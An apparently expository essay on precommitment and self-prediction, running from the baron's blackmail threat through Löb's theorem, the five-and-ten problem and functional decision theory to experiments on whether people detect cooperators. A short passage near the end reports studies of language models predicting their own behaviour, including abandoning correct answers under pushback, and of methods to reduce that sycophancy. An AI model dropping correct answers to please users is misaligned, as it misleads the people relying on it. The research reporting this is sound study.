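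In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake. A bet that affects the outcome can't measure how likely the outcome was without it. The baron's expensive ticket has the same problem, because it amounts to a bond that rewards him for revealing.

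Levi quotes a different objection from Rabinowicz, that a person with any doubt that he would do *a* after buying the ticket would be unwise to pay as much as the prize for it, since he could lose money but never make any. Levi replies that buying the ticket and doing *a* is by assumption a single option within the person's control, which leaves no room for doubt. That seems right for a choice made on the spot, but it doesn't cover a baron who buys a ticket in the morning on what he will do at noon.

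Hájek also argues that the thesis has strange consequences. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going there, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Or suppose he is weighing two job offers when one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. He now seems more likely to take that job, although he hasn't finished deliberating.

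According to Hájek, the decision theorist James Joyce holds that a person's own will gives him evidence about what he will do that outweighs anything an onlooker could use. This would make him better able to predict his choice than anyone else. Liu and Price doubt that Joyce opposes the thesis, because he also allows a deliberating agent to ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, which they think is nearly the same view. Vavova states the thesis in similar terms, as the claim that it isn't rational to consider such evidence while deliberating.

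Hieronymi's counterexamples are more ordinary. A woman may be certain that she will marry her partner and still have to decide to. An opponent will say that she is certain only because she has in effect already decided. To answer this, Hieronymi describes a man whose close friend confidently predicts that he will adopt a child. He trusts the friend, so he expects to adopt, but he hasn't yet decided to and doesn't yet see the reasons as the friend says he will. He need not forget the prediction while he decides.

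In Hieronymi's view, people confuse an outcome being certain with it being out of their hands. A patient whose genetic condition has a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal may have no control over the outcome, even though it is uncertain. The adoption is certain, but it still depends on the man's decision. Likewise, a vengeful baron can be certain that he will reveal the affair without thinking that it will happen whatever he decides.

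Even if Levi and Spohn are right, the baron can still precommit. Rabinowicz notes that most defenders of the thesis apply it only to the choice a person is making now, and allow him to predict his later choices. When the baron issues his threat, he isn't yet choosing whether to reveal. But if he is choosing a policy that he will certainly follow, he is also settling what he will do after a refusal. On Levi's view, he then can't assign a probability to revealing until he has chosen the policy. He can assign one immediately afterwards, in time to tell the countess.

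A complete ban on self-prediction would do far more damage, since people bind themselves because they predict they would otherwise give in. Ulysses asks for the ropes because he expects to steer towards the Sirens. In *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), White examines several arguments against using such predictions and finds that none supports a complete ban.

### How much certainty the counterpart needs

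A threat can be credible without the baron being certain. The threshold was one chance in ten for a demand of 10, and it rises with the sum demanded. A demand for 50 needs a chance above 50 percent, and a demand for 95 needs one above 95 percent. The desert driver can make the same calculation. If the trip costs him $20 in time and fuel, he should go when the chance of getting the $100 is above one in five.

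The baron may even prefer to leave some doubt. Suppose he demands 10 and the countess might refuse out of stubbornness. If he is certain to reveal after a refusal, he gains 10 when she pays and loses 100 when she doesn't, so the threat is worth making only if the chance of a refusal is below one in eleven. If he instead tells his messenger to publish with a probability of one in five after a refusal, he loses 20 on average when she refuses, and the threat is worth making up to a one-in-three chance of refusal. The weaker threat still gives the countess enough reason to pay. Schelling recommended such randomised threats in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The baron has to be certain of the arrangement, but neither he nor the countess knows whether a refusal would lead to exposure.

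The baron's threat depends on how likely the countess thinks he is to carry it out, which can differ from his own estimate. If she can't see into his mind, she may think he is quite likely to reveal the secret even though he knows he won't, and his bluff will work. If she can read him as well as he reads himself, her estimate will match his, which is zero if he is certain that he will do what is best for him. But Hájek points out that even a rational person should seldom be certain that he will choose rationally when the moment comes. If the baron thinks there is a 15 percent chance that he would lose his temper at a refusal and tell everyone, and the countess agrees, she should pay him the 10.

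## Working out one's own action before taking it

A baron who estimates a 15 percent chance that he will lose his temper can base that estimate on his record, as an onlooker would. If he were a program, he could also read his own source code. But he would still have to work out from the code how he would respond to a refusal, and some ways of doing this would never finish, while others would mislead him.

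### Code and its outputs

A few lines of code can find the millionth prime number, which is 15,485,863. Someone who reads the code knows what the program does at each step, but not which number it will print. To find out, they have to run the program, follow its steps on paper or find a quicker proof of the answer, and each of these takes time.

Even unlimited time is sometimes not enough to work out what a program will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any proposed method, one can write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. The method is therefore wrong about that program.

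A contrary baron would also be unable to predict his own action correctly. Suppose his code tells him to work out whether he will reveal the affair after a refusal, and then do the opposite. If he concludes that he will reveal it, he keeps quiet, and if he concludes that he will keep quiet, he reveals it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses the version in which a predictor forecasts the agent's action. If the agent does the opposite of whatever the predictor tells it, the predictor can't tell the agent its forecast and still be right. The countess could stop a contrary baron from revealing the affair by telling him she was sure he would reveal it. An agent that fulfils any forecast it hears is also vulnerable, because the predictor can choose its action by choosing which forecast to announce.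 If a baron would reveal the affair whatever anyone predicted, the only accurate forecast is that he will reveal it.

Even a baron with no contrary streak can't find his action by running all of his code in his head. If he decides by first simulating himself in full, the simulated baron does the same, and so on, and none of them ever reaches a decision. An exact model of the baron would also have to be as big as the baron, and as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), similarly argues that an agent that weighs many hypotheses about the world has to be more complex than any of them, so none of them can fully describe the agent.

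### The baron's shortcut

Two people who try to predict each other can also get stuck in a regress. The baron's best policy depends on what the countess will do, which depends on what she expects of him. In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong's baron avoids this by supposing, as he considers each of his four policies, that the countess already models him as having it. She then doesn't have to predict him and only has to compare her two payoffs. He finds that only "blackmail" would make her pay, so he adopts it.

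Armstrong also writes the two players as programs. The baron's program takes the countess's source code as input and checks whether she would accept his behaviour as a fixed fact. If she would, it runs her program once for each of his policies, supplying that policy as the fact, and picks the policy with the best result for him. The countess's program takes the baron's source code and a fact about the world. If that fact determines his policy, she accepts it and chooses her better move. Otherwise, she runs his program until it produces a policy, and accepts that policy.

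When the game begins, the countess doesn't know the baron's policy, so she runs his program to find out. His program runs hers four times and supplies a policy for him each time, so her program doesn't need to run his in turn. All four runs finish, his program returns "blackmail", and she pays.

Armstrong concedes that the programs are incomplete and "may fall into infinite loops as written" against other agents. Suppose a more suspicious countess runs the baron's program whenever she is given a policy, to check that he would really adopt it. His program would then run hers, hers would run his, and neither would finish. The baron's program also has no instructions for dealing with a countess who doesn't accept his behaviour as fixed. An argument like Turing's shows that no method could perform even the opening check correctly on every program she might be.

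The baron can use the shortcut to find which policy has the best outcome for him. He can use it to predict what he will do after a refusal only if he carries out the policy he has picked. If his program recalculated after the refusal, he would keep quiet, and a countess who ran the program would find this out.

When the baron considers "not-a-word", he supposes that the countess has read that policy in his code, although his code returns "blackmail". This false supposition causes no problem in Armstrong's game because the countess's program takes the policy as a separate input, and the baron can supply either one. An agent that has to reason by logic from its actual code has no separate input to change.

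### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and money is all it cares about. The agent knows its own source code and the rules of the situation, and it acts on what it can prove. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, it searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, although one would expect it to find none.

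The explanation involves a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Löb's theorem holds that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A system can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, though one might have expected a sensible system to prove it for every statement.

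The problem also depends on the logical convention that "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The argument uses the following statement, P: "If the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent, searching for long enough, finds a proof.
2. Since $5 is more than nothing, the agent takes the five.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true by the convention.
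4. P is therefore true if it is provable. This follows from the source code alone, so the agent's formal system can prove it too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

The agent has made no mistake in logic, since P is true. But the second half of P is true only because the agent takes the five, and it takes the five because it has proved P. Thinking longer doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof" because it doesn't depend on what the ten would have bought.

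*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to a version of the agent that doesn't look for the best action and only waits for a proof of one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the ten by default and the five if it finds a proof. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what each bill pays, and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the ten, because it is easy to prove that the ten pays $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly lengthen as the situation gets more complicated, while the legitimate proofs do.

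Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the fairer agent must know something about the order in which it would find proofs in order to go wrong. For example, it might know that it would find a proof that the ten pays nothing before any proof that it pays something else. Without such knowledge, the agent can't infer from a proof's existence that it will find the proof and act on it, and the argument fails. An agent that knows more about how it works may therefore choose worse.

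The problem extends beyond one contrived program. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models in game theory, become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential statements. It proposes two logics that avoid this.

A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that uses probabilities has to calculate what it would get given that it takes the ten, and if it is certain that it won't, this means dividing by zero. Leaving a small chance of taking the ten makes the calculation possible, but the result may still lead to a bad choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It thinks it would take the right path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case much else would go wrong too, so it keeps taking the left. Similarly,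 a baron who can imagine himself revealing the affair only in a fit of madness would judge that choice by the results of madness.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

The usual fix, proposed by Vladimir Nesov, is for the agent to first look for a proof that it won't take some option, and to take that option immediately if it finds one. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this playing "chicken with the universe".

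An agent whose reasoning is sound proves only true statements, so it never has to act on the rule. If it proved that it wouldn't take the ten, the rule would make it take the ten and the statement would be false, so no such proof exists. This also rules out the spurious proof that taking the ten would get it nothing. The agent can prove that taking the ten would get it $10, and the two results together would prove that it won't take the ten. Only the non-spurious conditionals are left, so the agent takes the ten. Like the baron's threat, the rule works although the agent never carries it out.

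Slepnev shows that the same agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. From the description of the boxes, it can prove that it would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. If it could also prove that it would get $42 by taking one box, it could prove that it won't take one box. The rule would then make it take one box, contradicting the proof. So the agent can prove only the correct payoffs, and it takes one box because that payoff is higher. The result requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports at once whether a proof exists, so no real computer could run this agent.

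Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this kind, if they know their own search order, can guarantee the best result only by looking first for proofs that each option pays the highest possible sum. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an option would also let it "prove" that the option pays that sum.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a further worry that the agent might prove what a perfect predictor will forecast without proving anything about its own choice. Considering the other option would then lead it to a contradiction. If the agent can also prove that the predictor never errs, a proof of the forecast gives it a proof of its action, so the rule applies. An agent with limited time might still find the proof of the forecast but not the proof of its action.

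### What the repair costs the baron

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge", and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could delete it. The rule is a bigger problem for the view that precommitment consists in being certain of one's future action. Suppose the baron follows the rule and will choose what to do after a refusal. To be certain that he will reveal the affair, he would need to prove that he won't keep quiet, but the rule would then make him keep quiet. His code therefore contains something close to Levi and Spohn's ban on predicting a choice while making it.

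This doesn't prevent the countess from being certain. Anyone who follows Slepnev's argument can see that his agent takes one box, although the agent's own formal system can't prove it. Readers can draw this conclusion because they assume that the system is sound, which the system can't prove about itself. In the same way, a countess who reads the baron's code might prove that he will reveal the affair, even though he can't prove it himself. The demand that both parties be certain therefore seems too strong for agents like these, since the baron's policy can be fixed, and the countess can know it, before he does.

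The baron could also avoid the difficulty by choosing only once. If he chooses a policy in the morning and just carries it out at noon, the rule applies to the morning's choice, and he can be as certain as he likes after that. But he has to be sure that he won't deliberate again at noon.

A milder remedy, called epsilon-exploration, has the agent occasionally take each option at random to learn what happens. One way to do this is to make the agent pick a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, so that it is never certain. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such experiments can mislead when other people are good judges of character. In their example, a man applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read his source code. A single random theft might go unforeseen and unpunished, but a settled habit of stealing would keep him from being hired. Likewise,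 if the baron revealed a secret once on a whim, he would learn what he loses by revealing it but not what he could gain from being known to carry out his threats.

### Knowing too much about the predictor

More computing power can also make an agent worse off. *Example decision theory problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it relies on general reasoning about how such agents decide. Before choosing, the agent runs a full simulation of the predictor and learns the forecast. It then treats the forecast as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a simpler agent known to take one box would have got $1 million.

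One could reply that the agent doesn't have to take both boxes after seeing the forecast, because its important choice came earlier, when it settled how it would respond to whatever it learned. The baron's shortcut is consistent with this, since he asks how the countess would respond to each policy he might have, rather than what she will actually do. If he began by simulating her decision, found that she would refuse and gave up the threat, she could foresee that and would have good reason to refuse.

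### Suppositions that can't be true

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, makes this way of thinking a general rule. An agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting everything that depends on the procedure, including the forecasts of anyone who models it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of the theory, traces it to the idea that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent who has it.

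To compare two outputs, though, the agent has to suppose that its procedure returns an output that it doesn't return. For a fixed program with a fixed input, that is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. People can usually say what would have happened if it had rained yesterday, because they can picture a world much like this one with rain in it, but it is much less clear what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54. Eight rows of seven chairs might contain only 54 chairs, or the number of chairs might stay the same and only the answers on calculators might change.

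The uncertainty matters when the predictor's model isn't an exact copy of the agent. If the baron's procedure returned "silent", the same procedure written in another programming language presumably would too. It's less clear what to suppose about a cousin whose procedure agrees with his nine times out of ten. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's control over such a relative should fall off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they don't know how this would work. They also note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning don't cover suppositions of this kind.

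Several people have tried to separate sensible suppositions from silly ones by the length of the proofs behind them. According to a reply under Slepnev's post, someone could defeat such a test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Garrabrant offered an informal conjecture based on proof length, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs an agent for which it fails.

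Demski and Garrabrant argue that a theorist who can swap different agents into a problem, to compare how they would fare with the boxes, has already done most of the work by separating the agent from the rest of the world. This is why the comparison seems easy from outside the problem. Armstrong separated them by giving the countess's program its own place for the baron's policy. Benson-Tilsen says that his agent could also compare policies this way and get the right answers, but that the method doesn't capture agents that use logic to recognise copies of themselves. The objection therefore matters little for the baron as long as the countess reads his policy directly, but it is more serious if she relies on a rough likeness of him.

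### Trusting a later self

The baron might not need to predict his exact action if he could be confident that his later self would choose well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent has this confidence. In the paper's terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not want to modify that self when given the chance. An agent that follows causal decision theory does not trust its later self in Newcomb's problem, because before the forecast it would prefer to become an agent that takes one box.

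The paper proves three main results about updateless agents, which choose what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The first concerns an agent that picks its whole policy at once, in a world where its payoff depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. This agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that includes a modification, another policy has the same outward behaviour and payoff without it. The paper criticizes this result because the agent makes only one decision, so no earlier self has to trust a later one.

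The second result is about an agent that works out its response to each situation separately, and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is more than two-thirds likely to press red, it should press red, even though pressing green twice would earn more. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent would not choose to modify itself if traps like this never arise. They don't find this result very satisfying either, because it follows mostly from that assumption.

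The third result replaces that assumption with narrower ones. The agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but it doesn't need to know what they will be. Each modification can change only one response. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

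If these results hold up, an updateless baron wouldn't need a bond to constrain his later self. But he could trust that self without knowing whether it would reveal the affair, and the countess needs to know whether it would.

### How well language models predict themselves

Language models have had mixed results when asked to predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when someone pushed back. The predictions correlated with actual behaviour at 0.04 on average when the models had only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking them the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so they seemed to have no special knowledge of themselves. Training four models on records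 of their own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models used to behave. Narrower tests have gone better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose between products using random weights for five attributes. The models' reports of the weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50, up from 0.10 and −0.01 before the training, although the training may just have taught them facts about their preferences. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach, letting a model query a copy of itself to see what it would have decided without a given piece of information.

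## Dispositions that other people can detect

People have no source code to show, so others have to judge their dispositions by how they look, talk and behave. Parfit's stranded man was left in the desert because his face showed that he would not keep his word, but if he had been a man who did, being easy to read would have got him home. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), his attempt to derive morality from self-interest, the philosopher David Gauthier asked how readable people must be before they benefit from being trustworthy.

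Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer (a "defector" for short) always does what is best for itself given what it expects others to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it always defects, which means confessing in the story of the two robbers. A constrained maximizer (a "cooperator") keeps to a joint plan that is fair and benefits everyone, as long as it expects to end up better off than if everyone acted alone. It therefore cooperates with those it takes to be like itself and defects against the rest. It keeps its side of the plan even when the other party has already delivered and it could cheat without penalty.

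If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, cooperators would do better than defectors, because they would cooperate with one another and everyone would defect against defectors. Defectors would do better if dispositions were invisible, since a willingness to cooperate would then have no effect on how other people behaved. Gauthier thought that real people fall in between, and called them "translucent".

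### How accurate the judgements must be

In an earlier essay, Gauthier argued that a translucent cooperator can expect more than a defector, because the cooperator has some chance of making and keeping a deal and the defector has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that some chance is not enough, because cooperators also lose each time they mistake a defector for another cooperator. Their gains have to outweigh those losses.

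Suppose that exploiting a cooperator pays 1, mutual cooperation pays each party 2/3, mutual defection pays each 1/3, and the victim of exploitation gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that two cooperators recognise each other when they meet, and *q* the chance that a defector manages to exploit a cooperator. When recognition fails between two cooperators, both defect. The average payoffs are then:

| | A cooperator gets | A defector gets |
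|---|---|---|
| On meeting a cooperator | 1/3 + *p*/3 | 1/3 + 2*q*/3 |
| On meeting a defector | 1/3 − *q*/3 | 1/3 |

If cooperators make up a share *r* of the population, and people meet at random, a cooperator gets 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3 on average and a defector gets 1/3 + 2*rq*/3. Subtracting 1/3 from both and multiplying by 3, the cooperator does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. That simplifies to Gauthier's condition:

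*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*

When half the population are cooperators, they do better than defectors only if *p*, the chance that two cooperators recognise each other, is more than three times *q*, the chance that a defector exploits a cooperator when they meet. If *p* is 60 percent and *q* is 20 percent, both types average 0.4. When only a tenth are cooperators, the ratio has to exceed 11, because cooperators seldom meet each other and often meet defectors who might exploit them. When nine in ten are cooperators, it still has to exceed 2.1, and it must be above 2 whatever the share of cooperators. Each successful exploitation leaves the cooperator 1/3 worse off and the defector 2/3 better off, so occasional mistakes matter even when most of the population cooperates.

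### Objections to the calculation

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that cooperators may exploit one another by accident, a possibility Gauthier had left out. If one cooperator recognises the other as a cooperator, but the other mistakes him for a defector, the first cooperates and the second defects.

The repair is easy with these payoffs, because cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1/3 and raises the other party's by 2/3, whatever the other party does. When one cooperator accidentally exploits another, the two average 1/2 each, which is better than the 1/3 each would get if both defected. The condition keeps the same form if *p* now stands for the chance that a cooperator correctly judges another cooperator, whether or not the other also judges him correctly, and *q* for the chance that he mistakes a defector for a cooperator.

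Franssen's deeper objection is that the argument arguably fits only a single newcomer who picks a disposition on entering a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational people are both choosing dispositions, Franssen argues, they will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. Gauthier's condition suggests why. With two choosers, *r* becomes each one's confidence that the other will choose to be a cooperator, rather than a share of the population. If *p* is three times *q*, each must be more than 50% confident that the other will become a cooperator for doing the same to be worthwhile. Both becoming cooperators is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is both becoming defectors, since anyone who became a cooperator alone would only expose himself to being cheated.

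One can reply that few people choose their dispositions like this. Dispositions come mostly from upbringing, habit and natural selection, and a child does enter a population whose habits are largely fixed. Natural selection also depends on each type's average success, as the calculation does. But if *p* is three times *q*, cooperators gain ground only once they are more than half the population, and lose ground below that. The calculation may therefore explain why a cooperative population stays cooperative, but not how it became so.

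Gauthier has each agent treat other people's dispositions as fixed while it chooses its own. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objects to this in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993), and asks what follows if an agent thinks that some of those dispositions depend on its choice. If the countess would adopt whatever disposition the baron adopted, his choice would make them both cooperators or both defectors, and any *p* above zero would favour cooperation. If instead she grew more trusting as he grew less trustworthy, he would do better as a defector. So Gauthier's argument can still hold in a large population, where one person's choice hardly affects the rest, but it needs a further premise in a small one.

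Sobel also describes a three-person Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defector prospers although everyone is transparent. Row and Column are cooperators and Level is a defector. Row and Column know that Level will confess, but they both stay silent because this gives them 3 each, whereas they would get 2 each if all three confessed. Level confesses and benefits from their silence. Gauthier had claimed that cooperation would collapse if cooperators failed to exclude defectors, and Sobel's case shows that it need not. A defender of Gauthier can reply that Level could not free-ride in a dealing between two people, since a cooperator can always refuse to cooperate with a defector he recognises. That reply covers the cases of the baron and the hitchhiker, but not larger groups such as a village that shares a pasture.

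*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that the players must be good judges of character and that this ability must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows of it, knows that the others know of it, and so on. Suppose Ann can see that Bob is a cooperator, but Bob doesn't know how perceptive she is. If he expects her to misjudge him and defect, he will defect too, and if Ann can foresee this, she has no reason to cooperate. Even when the players have recognised each other as cooperators, they know only that each will cooperate if the other does, and Gauthier simply assumes that they then cooperate.

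### Looking trustworthy without being so

If other people reward a disposition because of how it looks, faking it would seem better than having it. If defectors passed for cooperators as often as real cooperators did, *p*/*q* would fall to 1, and no population could satisfy Gauthier's condition. Defectors could gain the advantage with much smaller improvements in faking. If *p* is 0.8, defectors who fool cooperators 20 percent of the time do worse than cooperators in an evenly mixed population, but defectors who fool them 40 percent of the time do better than cooperators in every mixed population.

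Gauthier argues that people cannot completely hide their dispositions, and that cooperators have good reason to get better at spotting impostors because they have so much to lose. This is reasonable, but defectors have just as much reason to get better at imitating cooperators. Which side does better is an empirical question, and depends especially on whether the signs of a trustworthy character are harder to produce for someone who lacks one.

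The economist Robert Frank argued that people can detect one another's dispositions. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he proposed that emotions such as guilt, sympathy and anger are useful partly because they commit people to acts against their immediate interest. A hitchhiker who would feel wretched about cheating the driver will stop at the cash machine, and a man who is enraged by insults will take revenge even at a loss to himself. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes such feelings as settling the conflict between short-term expediency and long-term prudence in favour of prudence. The feeling that would make the hitchhiker pay also affects his face and voice as he makes the promise. He has little control over these signs, so a man without the feeling would have trouble copying them.

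Having "little control" over the signs of a disposition may not keep them reliable over evolutionary time. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) explain in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* that any mutation that let defectors produce the signs as easily as cooperators do would tend to spread. They say one possible outcome of the resulting arms race is that deceivers and sceptics keep pace with each other, and people cooperate often and exploit each other rarely. It is also uncertain whether the signs exist. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* leaves open which emotions have distinct outward markers, since one emotion can have several expressions and several emotions can share the same expression.

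### Whether strangers can predict cooperation

Frank tested the idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment published in 1993. Ninety-nine students who didn't know each other talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. Defecting against a cooperator paid $3, mutual cooperation $2, mutual defection $1 and cooperating with a defector nothing, which are Gauthier's payoffs multiplied by three. Each student also predicted what the other two would do, and these 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

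If three-quarters of the players cooperate, someone who predicts cooperation every time will be right three-quarters of the time without being able to tell cooperators from defectors. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, therefore measured accuracy with an odds ratio, dividing the odds that a guesser expected cooperation from someone who cooperated by the odds that a guesser expected it from someone who defected. A ratio of 1 means that the guesses carry no information. They ran three experiments with the same design and combined them with the three earlier ones.

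| Experiment | People | Conversation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) | 99 | Groups of three, 30 minutes | Above 1 |
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 |
| Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) | 158 | Pairs, 10 minutes | Above 1 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | Groups of three or four, 25 minutes | 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | Groups of three, 30 minutes | 2.19 |
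| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | Pairs or groups of three, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 |

The pooled odds ratio was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Sparks and colleagues call this effect small. The results varied a good deal between experiments, and guesses in the first of their own experiments were no better than chance. Sparks and colleagues left out players who had openly promised to defect, because everyone believed them. Including these players would have raised the estimate. Guessers tended to expect more cooperation than they got.

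Manson and his colleagues recruited 105 students for a study of "small talk" and told them about the game only after they had chatted in groups of three for ten minutes. The payoffs of $9, $6, $3 and nothing again matched Gauthier's. Players cooperated in 136 of 206 choices (66 percent). They correctly guessed how a partner had treated them 109 times out of 206, compared with about 108 expected by chance.

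The players seem to have assumed that others would choose as they did. In 87 percent of cases, a player expected his partner to make the same choice towards him that he had made towards the partner. He had already made his own choice, so he may have predicted whatever justified it. Strangers who watched the conversations on video did little better. Those who hadn't heard about the game beforehand were right 228 times out of 409, against about 210 expected by chance, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

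The difference between the two sets of results could have several causes. In the earlier experiments, people knew what was coming, could ask each other about it and could listen for a lie, so they may have been detecting insincere promises more than untrustworthy characters. This hardly weakens the experiments as evidence about commitment, since the driver in the desert also has to judge an explicit promise. The small-talk experiment is closer to Frank's idea that a disposition shows even when nobody asks about it.

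Attempts to identify the signs have had mixed results. Reed and his colleagues found that players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than players who showed contempt. David DeSteno's group found that people who often crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands and face were less generous in a similar game. The group also found that people expected less generosity from a humanoid robot when it made these gestures than when it made other gestures. But when Manson and colleagues counted the same four gestures in their videos, the counts predicted neither who defected nor whom people expected to defect.

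There is also some evidence of successful mimicry. In one analysis, people were more likely to expect cooperation from partners who scored higher on a test for callous and manipulative traits, after controlling for the guesser's own choice. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports that people choosing whom to play with were more likely to reject partners who intended to cooperate than partners who intended to defect. The researchers had expected them to choose no better than chance.

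### Whether people are readable enough

Comparing these results with Gauthier's condition requires four assumptions. The first is that the people who cooperated in the laboratory had the cooperative disposition and the others lacked it. This is rough, because a cooperator who mistakes his partner for a defector will defect, but more than 90 percent of Manson's players treated both partners alike, which suggests that the choices depended more on the player than on the partner. The second is that money measures what the players cared about, and the third is that a cooperator cooperates exactly when he expects cooperation. The fourth is that cooperators judge others about as well as everyone else does. *Do Altruists Detect Altruists Easier Than Non–Altruists?* (2010) supports this assumption, having found no significant relation between how altruistic people were and how well they recognised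 altruism in others on video.

Under these assumptions, *p* is the share of cooperators whom people expect to cooperate, and *q* is the share of defectors whom they expect to cooperate. The published totals for the small-talk experiment imply that players expected cooperation from about 79 of the 136 who cooperated and about 40 of the 70 who defected, so *p* is 58 percent and *q* is 57 percent, a ratio of about 1.02. With 66 percent of choices cooperative, the condition requires a ratio of about 2.5.

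The pooled result does better but still falls short. An odds ratio above 1 always overstates *p*/*q*. If people expect half of all defectors to cooperate, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they expect about 69 percent of cooperators to do so, and *p*/*q* is only 1.37. With that odds ratio, *p*/*q* would exceed 2 only if people trusted hardly anyone, for example 5 percent of defectors and 10 percent of cooperators, and even then more than nine-tenths of the population would have to be cooperators. Real guessers instead trusted too many people. If two-thirds of people are cooperators, guessers would have to trust, for example, more than 75 percent of cooperators and only 30 percent of defectors, which is an odds ratio above 7.

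The pooled figure also includes the second and third of Sparks's experiments, where exploitation paid relatively more ($4, against $2.25 for mutual cooperation and $1.50 for mutual defection). With those payoffs, the original derivation gives an even higher threshold, about 5.3 when half the population are cooperators. The third experiment's odds ratio of 4.00 is too low to support the argument at that level of cooperation.

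A more direct test compares earnings, as the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher did in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005). (Biologists use "green beard" for a visible mark that reliably goes with altruism.) Their subjects predicted one another's choices better than chance, yet the selfish ones earned more than the conditional cooperators. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that above-chance prediction does not show that selection would favour cooperators. Frank (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, replied that neither their theory nor their experiments threaten the hypothesis. Fehr and Fischbacher's result agrees with the arithmetic, since guesses can easily beat chance without reaching a ratio of 2.

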